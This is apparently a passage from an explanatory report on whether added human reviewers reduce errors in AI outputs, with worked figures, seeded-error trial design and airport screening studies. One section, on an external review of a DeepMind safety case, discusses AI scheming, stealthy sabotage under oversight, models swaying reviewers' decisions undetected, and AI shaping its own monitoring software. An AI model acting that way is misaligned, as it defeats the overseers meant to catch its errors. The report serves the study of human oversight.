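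A reviewer's rejection must also be able to stop the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where work can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where some mechanism enforces the reviewer's decision. Two advisory reviewers may help a careful author, but an author in a hurry can ignore both.

AI agents may also send reviewers far more bad work than the 5% in the running example. Jarmak reports tests of four models on 50 programming tasks, in which one model submitted an answer every time but solved only 44% of its trials. If a reviewer passes 20% of bad changes and 95% of good ones, the share of approved changes that are bad would be:

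| Share of changes that are bad before review | One reviewer | Two independent reviewers | Two reviewers with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 5% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 56% | 21% | 5.3% | 14% |

If the work were as poor as in the last row, two independent reviewers would leave the approved code about as faulty as the unreviewed outputs in the running example. Filtering the changes before people see them would make more sense. An automated test that stopped 80% of the bad changes and none of the good ones would reduce the bad share from 56% to about 20%, and one reviewer could then reduce it to 5%. This optimistically assumes that the remaining errors are no harder to spot. The programming tasks may also have been harder than everyday work, and most developers would discard an obvious failure before asking a colleague to review it.

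The growing volume of AI-written changes makes it harder to find enough reviewer time for two approvals. In the projects Jarmak writes about, where code is spread over many repositories, reviewers were short of time before agents arrived, and no single person can inspect the whole system. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,154 posts on Reddit and Hacker News, which found that the strain on reviewers was one of three main themes in complaints about low-quality AI content. People who post complaints are not a random sample of developers, so the analysis doesn't show how common the problem is.

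Projects have started to protect their reviewers, and may lose good contributions as a result. The study of 294 repositories that Rahman and colleagues cite also estimated that the acceptance rate for one-time contributors' changes was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of the rejected changes may have been careless AI work, but false rejections can also drive people away permanently. In an older survey of people whose changes had never been accepted, about 30% said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again.

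Many projects keep humans responsible without requiring more people. Seventy-eight percent of the AI policies in popular repositories allow AI-assisted contributions, often on conditions such as human involvement.

Giving reviewers access to code is a small issue in open-source projects, where anyone can read it. In a company, a second approver may need to see confidential code. Under a strict approval rule, that person can also delay a release.

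### Layers with different jobs

Recent writers on oversight mostly want additional people to do different jobs. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organization must assign the work to particular people and train them. Someone who is merely copied on an email does not count. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, a stricter test than whether a human took part.

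Human oversight of AI can have three goals, each harder to achieve than the last. The easiest is for a person to take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. The next is to catch wrong outputs, which requires errors that people can detect, someone able to recognize them, and an effective way to intervene. The hardest is for people and AI together to do better than either alone. This requires overseers to correct bad outputs without changing good ones, since people can introduce errors of their own.

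The overseers in their framework who watch a system over longer periods can see patterns that someone judging one output at a time can't. If the share of bad outputs rises from 5% to 7%, a reviewer who reads 40 outputs a day will see an average of 2.8 bad ones instead of 2, and may not notice the change. If reviewers catch 80% of bad outputs, someone who counts the errors they catch in 10,000 outputs will see about 560 instead of 400.

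But that person relies on the reviewers' records, and so can be misled if the reviewers get careless, even though the two jobs are different. If the AI gets worse at the same time, the number of recorded errors may stay the same. If the AI hasn't changed, the number will fall, and the AI may seem to have improved.

Kasneci and Kasneci would match the amount of human review to the risk. An AI agent could take low-risk actions by itself, medium-risk actions would need a person's explicit confirmation, and high-risk actions would need an independent means of verification. This limits the extra work to the outputs where a mistake would matter most, but only if someone sorts the actions correctly, because a dangerous action that looks routine would get the least review. Kasneci and Kasneci also want a system outside the AI model to control whether an action goes ahead, so the model can propose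 a payment but cannot authorize it.

For high-stakes decisions, they recommend that the reviewer write a justification in their own words. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer AI answers when rejecting took more work than approving. A form that requires a reason for either decision would remove that imbalance, though busy reviewers might paste in the same sentence each time or let an AI tool write it.

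Kasneci and Kasneci are most worried about errors that weaken people's ability to catch later ones. A reviewer who approves hundreds of good outputs will reasonably come to trust the system, and serious failures may be too rare to correct that trust. They use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. A second reviewer who has seen the same good outputs is likely to have the same misplaced confidence. The paper is a perspective without new experiments, so it does not measure how large this effect is in working organizations.

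### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

AI developers also rely on human oversight when they argue that a system is safe to use. In a published safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Part of the argument was that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a misaligned AI system under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those employees. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not that stealthy.

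In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) objected that DeepMind had not described this oversight in enough detail to assess it. The safety case did not define what reviewers would do, who could approve an action, how fast anyone could step in, or how to shut the system down. It also did not specify which Google teams would use the model or for what. Without these details, nobody could tell whether an extra reviewer would have anything useful to do.

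They also questioned the comparison with employees. AI systems can act faster than people and produce more work than anyone can realistically review. Copies of one model share the same weights, so they may all make the same mistake, whereas a company's employees do not usually all fail together. If AI systems help write the monitoring and logging software, every human who relies on that software may be relying on the system under review.

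One of DeepMind's own tests gives a reason to doubt that human reviewers of the same AI are independent. Models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. If a model persuaded two reviewers independently at those rates, it would persuade both 12% to 31% of the time. If whatever persuaded one always persuaded the other, the second reviewer would add nothing. Barrett and colleagues caution that the results may partly reflect weak oversight or people's lack of time, so the figures may not apply to reviewers who have longer to think.

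They cite two expensive software mistakes to show that ordinary oversight can fail. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither involved stealth. In each case someone with the necessary access released a single bad change, and the usual controls did not stop it.

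CrowdStrike is the stronger example. Barrett and colleagues define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. The two accidents show that people under normal oversight can do great damage by mistake, but not how often oversight prevents such damage or whether one more reviewer would have caught either error.

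DeepMind had itself acknowledged many of these weaknesses, including that people might trust AI more than they trust colleagues, or watch it less closely to save money. It was unclear whether the company had used the safety case to decide on the model's release or had published it only as research. Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standards for a release decision, which may be too harsh if it was only research.

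One team's review of a safety case shows what several reviewers can do. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Everyone read the safety case alone and noted concerns before the group discussed them. Later, two members each searched one branch of the argument for flaws and then criticized the other's findings. The team included specialists in safety engineering, governance, machine learning and AI testing.

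The external reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which a company's own staff may find harder to do with a colleague's work. Barrett and colleagues conclude that even a limited outside review can raise important new concerns, but they were judging their own work and did not compare their results with what one or two reviewers would have found. The review took about four person-months, so it is better suited to deciding whether to release a model than to deciding about a single output.

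### What added people bring besides a second look

The best defence of extra reviewers rests on benefits other than catching many more errors, and one of these is authority. Gaube and colleagues warn against giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so. Suppose the reviewer in the running example is a junior employee, and an impatient manager releases half of the bad outputs that the reviewer rejects. Then 30 bad outputs escape instead of ten. A second junior reviewer, working independently, would reduce that number only to 26, because the manager would still overrule half of the rejections. A senior colleague who found no new errors but ensured that every rejection was upheld would reduce it to ten.

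Another advantage is contestability, meaning that someone can challenge a decision and have it changed. A person who loses a welfare benefit because of an AI system's mistake may know facts that no official has, and needs someone other than the original reviewer to listen. If 5% of people appeal, the second reviewer reads 50 cases out of 1,000, compared with 912 approved outputs under a rule that all reviewers must approve. The two recorded verdicts required by Article 14(5) might also help someone challenge a match if one verifier expressed doubts.

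Appeals work only when people learn of the error and have the means to object. Someone wrongly refused a benefit will usually notice, but a patient whose scan was misread may not find out until it is too late. For such errors, an appeal cannot replace checking in advance.

Extra reviewers can also spread knowledge. According to Rahman and colleagues, code review helps a team share knowledge and settle who is responsible for what, in addition to catching defects. A second reviewer may be able to repair a change when its author is away. At the review cost assumed earlier, a second reviewer was worth adding if a false approval did more harm than 17 false rejections. If the knowledge gained were worth half the cost of each review, that threshold would fall to about 11.

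This benefit does not require a veto, because a colleague can learn how new code works by reading it the day after its release and can still report any errors they find. The team would then release the 45 good outputs that a second veto would block, but also the eight bad ones it would catch, which could do harm for a day.

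## How to measure whether another reviewer helps

An organization can settle the dispute between Landau and Sagan for its own work by counting false approvals with and without the extra person. Let *F*(*n*) be the number of false approvals per 1,000 outputs when *n* people review each output and know how many of them there are. The benefit of the last reviewer added is

*F*(*n* − 1) − *F*(*n*).

This difference includes any errors that the other reviewers stop catching because they now have a colleague. It is negative if the addition backfires.

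### Why a reviewer's own catches mislead

Most offices would find it easier to count the errors the new reviewer catches. In the running example, one reviewer catches 40 of 50 bad outputs and lets 10 through. The table shows what could happen when a second reviewer joins and both must approve each output.

| After the second reviewer joins | First catches | Second catches | False approvals | Benefit |
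|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work as hard as one person alone | 40 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Each catches 25% fewer errors | 30 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Each catches 25% fewer, and one error in ten is invisible to both | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The first works harder and catches 90% | 45 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

When both reviewers become less careful, the second reviewer's catches rise from 8 to 12, but the benefit falls from 8 to 2. In the third row, the new reviewer catches ten errors per thousand outputs, yet just as many bad outputs escape as before. In the last row, the second reviewer catches the fewest errors but the benefit is largest, because the first reviewer takes more care when a colleague will see the result.

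Comparing this year's false approvals with last year's is also risky, since the AI system and the work may have changed. The office needs to run both arrangements at the same time and randomly assign each output to one of them.

### A trial with seeded errors

Nobody knows how many real errors escape, because an escape is an error that no reviewer noticed. Seeded errors avoid this problem because someone who is not reviewing plants known mistakes among real outputs and keeps a list of them.

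The best errors to plant are copies of real ones that got past reviewers and came to light later. They should vary in difficulty, because a trial that used only blatant errors would make any reviewer look good. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which planted errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers, found that almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones.

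Planted errors should also be rare. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with an AI tool that erred 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less. Frequent planted errors could similarly make reviewers more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary day.

The office then randomly assigns each output, seeded or not, to one, two or three reviewers and tells the reviewers how many people will read it. Reviewers who don't know about their colleagues can't rely on them, so a trial that kept the number secret would show only whether people miss the same errors. Telling reviewers the number for some outputs but not others would separate the effect of shared blind spots from that of free-riding.

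When several people review an output, the office can also vary whether they see earlier verdicts and whether it scores each reviewer individually. If individual scoring restores their effort, as individual feedback did in the chemical-plant experiments, the office may want to keep the second reviewer and adopt individual scoring.

A test of whether another reviewer helps should record how long each review takes and count false rejections, which requires some outputs that experts have already confirmed to be good. Lijo recommends that an independent auditor judge the finished work without knowing which review arrangement produced it. This would also catch real errors that nobody planted.

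Finally, the seeded errors must never reach a client. A single reviewer who misses 20% of 250 seeded errors approves 50 of them, so software should hold back every seeded output, even if reviewers approve it. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose similar exercises and discuss the risks in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. A hospital might let doctors suspend a drill during an emergency, while nuclear command staff should face false AI advice only in a separate training environment. Hunter and colleagues also recommend explaining each drill to participants afterwards, because people who feel tricked may start rejecting good advice or turn to AI tools that their employer does not monitor.

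### How many seeded errors it takes

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of seeded errors missed under two arrangements, the number needed in each group is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. One reviewer in the running example misses 20% of errors, and two who share a blind spot miss 11%. Telling these apart takes

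7.85 × (0.16 + 0.098) ÷ 0.09² ≈ 250

seeded errors in each group. Smaller benefits take many more.

| What the office wants to detect | Miss rates | Seeded errors per group |
|---|---|---|
| A second, independent reviewer | 20% and 4% | about 60 |
| A second reviewer with the shared blind spot | 20% and 11% | about 250 |
| A second, independent reviewer when each catches 25% fewer errors | 20% and 16% | about 1,440 |
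| A third reviewer with the shared blind spot | 11.1% and 10.1% | about 15,000 |

A trial with 250 seeds per group could easily miss a drop from 20% to 16%, so finding no significant difference does not show that the second reviewer is useless.

Even 250 seeds per group is a lot for a small office. If one output in 50 contains a seed, each group needs 12,500 outputs, and an office that handles 1,000 a week would take 25 weeks to compare two groups. The formula also counts every seed as independent evidence, although one careless reviewer may miss many of them. If ten reviewers each see 25 seeds, and differences between reviewers account for 5% of the variation in results, each group needs about 550 seeds instead of 250.

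It is even harder to measure whether another reviewer helps catch severe errors. Reviewers may already catch nearly all the severe errors anyone thinks to plant, and telling a 1% miss rate from a 0.5% one takes about 4,700 planted errors per group. Most offices produce too few real severe errors to use those instead. If one output in 10,000 contains a severe error, and the miss rates are again 20% and 11%, the office would need about three million outputs in each group.

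A clean record is weak evidence unless it is long. According to Lijo, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below *q* takes about 3/*q* checks in a row without a failure. Reviewers would therefore have to catch about 3,000 deliberately planted severe errors in a row to show that they miss fewer than one in 1,000.

Seeded errors may also be easier to find than real ones. People can plant only mistakes they know how to make, so they are unlikely to plant any that everyone in the office would miss. Suppose a trial includes only errors that someone there could catch. It might show a second reviewer cutting false approvals from 5.6 to 0.6 per 1,000 outputs, when the true drop is from 10 to 5.6. The estimated benefit, 4.9, is close to the true 4.4, but the office would think its released work has about a ninth as many errors as it really has. It can therefore trust such a trial more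 for deciding whether to keep the second reviewer than for deciding whether the AI system is safe to use.

Reviewers are likely to overlook missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI checkers. Every checker missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting something from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. A trial should include outputs with a necessary warning or source removed.

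### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have used seeded errors on a large scale for years. With threat-image projection, software inserts X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into 1% to 4% of the images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it had inserted one. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea, which is older than airport screening, to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

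In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They found that roughly 100 inserted images per screener were enough for a first impression of who was good and who was poor. Decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, required about 160 to 320 images, depending on the half-year analyzed.

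The numbers grew because the tests became easier for the screeners. As the average detection rate rose to around 90%, the differences between screeners shrank. The data cannot show whether the screeners became more skilled or came to recognize images they had seen before. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when scores approach 90%. An office that keeps testing its reviewers with the same invented citation will have the same problem.

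The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners with better scores on the inserted images were more likely to catch these items. But they caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the inserted images. Earlier research found that screeners considered about a third of such images unrealistic. A reviewer's score on seeded errors is therefore better for comparing people or arrangements than for estimating how many real errors they catch.

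The airport's system did not record false alarms separately. It counted only the total bags that screeners rejected, and many of those broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. A screener who stopped nearly every bag would have scored well. The study also compared individual screeners, so it cannot show what a second person at the screen would add.

### Mock attacks on guard forces

Bunn proposed comparing guard forces of different sizes in mock attacks, which would test whether adding guards improves security at nuclear sites. Bunn wanted to use the results in the computer models that help planners decide how many guards a site needs. One common model drew on data from real battles between small units but did not explicitly account for free-riding.

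In Sagan's illustration, one guard succeeds 75% of the time and two guards succeed 84% of the time. Detecting that difference from wins and losses alone would take about 310 mock attacks on each size of force, far more than any site could hold. Researchers would therefore need more detailed results from each exercise, such as how quickly each guard responded. Another advantage of seeded errors is that reviewers don't know when they are being tested, while guards in an exercise do.

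### Tests of people who oversee AI

Regulators and researchers have begun to recommend similar tests for people who review AI outputs. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that human review is meaningful. Kasneci and Kasneci propose tracking how many seeded errors reviewers detect. They point out that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the AI may be very good or the review may be a formality. Seeded errors can show which. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, also treats human review as a safeguard that itself needs testing.

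Results are less common than recommendations. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design of a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area handled 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. For each error, 13 to 15 doctors failed to fix it properly, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

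If two such doctors missed errors independently, both would miss between 42% and 56% of them. But the study did not test pairs, and with only four errors it provides little evidence about other kinds of mistakes. Adding a group of paired doctors would have made it a small version of the trial described above.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on AI-safety questions with known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. They combined the answers into committees of three. Without AI help, the committees were right on 36.7% of the questions that one of Anthropic's Sonnet models got wrong. When members saw three answers Sonnet suggested, that share fell to 20.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% and 61.7%, because committees with help did better on the questions that Sonnet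 got right.

The comparison was observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. Still, an office that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed that its reviewers were correcting far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

### Other uses of the same hours

A second reviewer can reduce false approvals and still be a poor use of time. Lijo suggests calculating how large the loss from an escaped error must be for two ways of working to break even. If each review takes ten minutes, a second reviewer spends about 9,100 minutes on every 1,000 outputs. Preventing eight false approvals is worth that time if the office would lose more than about 1,140 minutes to each. If the shared blind spot reduces the number prevented to 4.4, the break-even loss rises to about 2,050 minutes, or 34 hours. Both figures leave out losses from extra false rejections.

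The office should also compare adding a second reviewer with other uses of those hours. The table assumes that one error in ten is invisible to anyone who relies on the AI's summary, and that nobody free-rides.

| Arrangement | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | about 48 |
| A second reviewer who uses the same summary | 5.6 | about 93 |
| One reviewer who takes twice as long | 5.6 | about 48 |
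| A second reviewer who checks the sources for half the outputs | 5.8 | about 70 |
| One reviewer, with the riskiest fifth of tasks done without AI | 5 | about 39 |

If the chance of missing a visible error falls exponentially with time, as in Lijo's model, giving one reviewer twice as long helps as much as adding a similar colleague. The extra time also avoids free-riding and need not block more good outputs. But the reviewer may tire. CASRA (2018), a Swiss center for security research, cites a study in which airport screeners' detection rate fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. A second person brings fresh attention, though the first reviewer could get some of the same benefit by returning to the draft the next morning.

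Checking sources takes longer than reading a summary. If it takes twice as long, as assumed in the table, the reviewer can cover only half the outputs, which cancels the advantage over a second reader of the summary. Checking sources becomes the better choice if the sources are quick to check or a specialist can pick out the half of the outputs with most of the errors. Covering every output would reduce false approvals to 1.6.

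The last row assumes that half of the bad outputs come from a fifth of the tasks. Taking those tasks away from the AI does slightly better than adding a second reviewer and leaves less to review. However, people then have to do those tasks, and the table does not include their mistakes.

An automated check takes the fewest hours, but the evidence on it is mixed. The best of Litvak's AI checkers caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also add up when an office pools several checkers. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) did take false alarms into account. It found that combining six AI judges raised the score for telling unsafe actions from correct ones only from 0.81 to 0.85, because the judges made largely the same errors.

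A person and an AI checker may complement each other better than two AI checkers do. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the errors of people and an AI model had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two models from different companies. But choosing automatically between the human and AI answers worked no better on average than always using the more accurate of the two. An office considering an automated check should therefore include it in the trial as another group and count the time people spend dismissing its false alarms.
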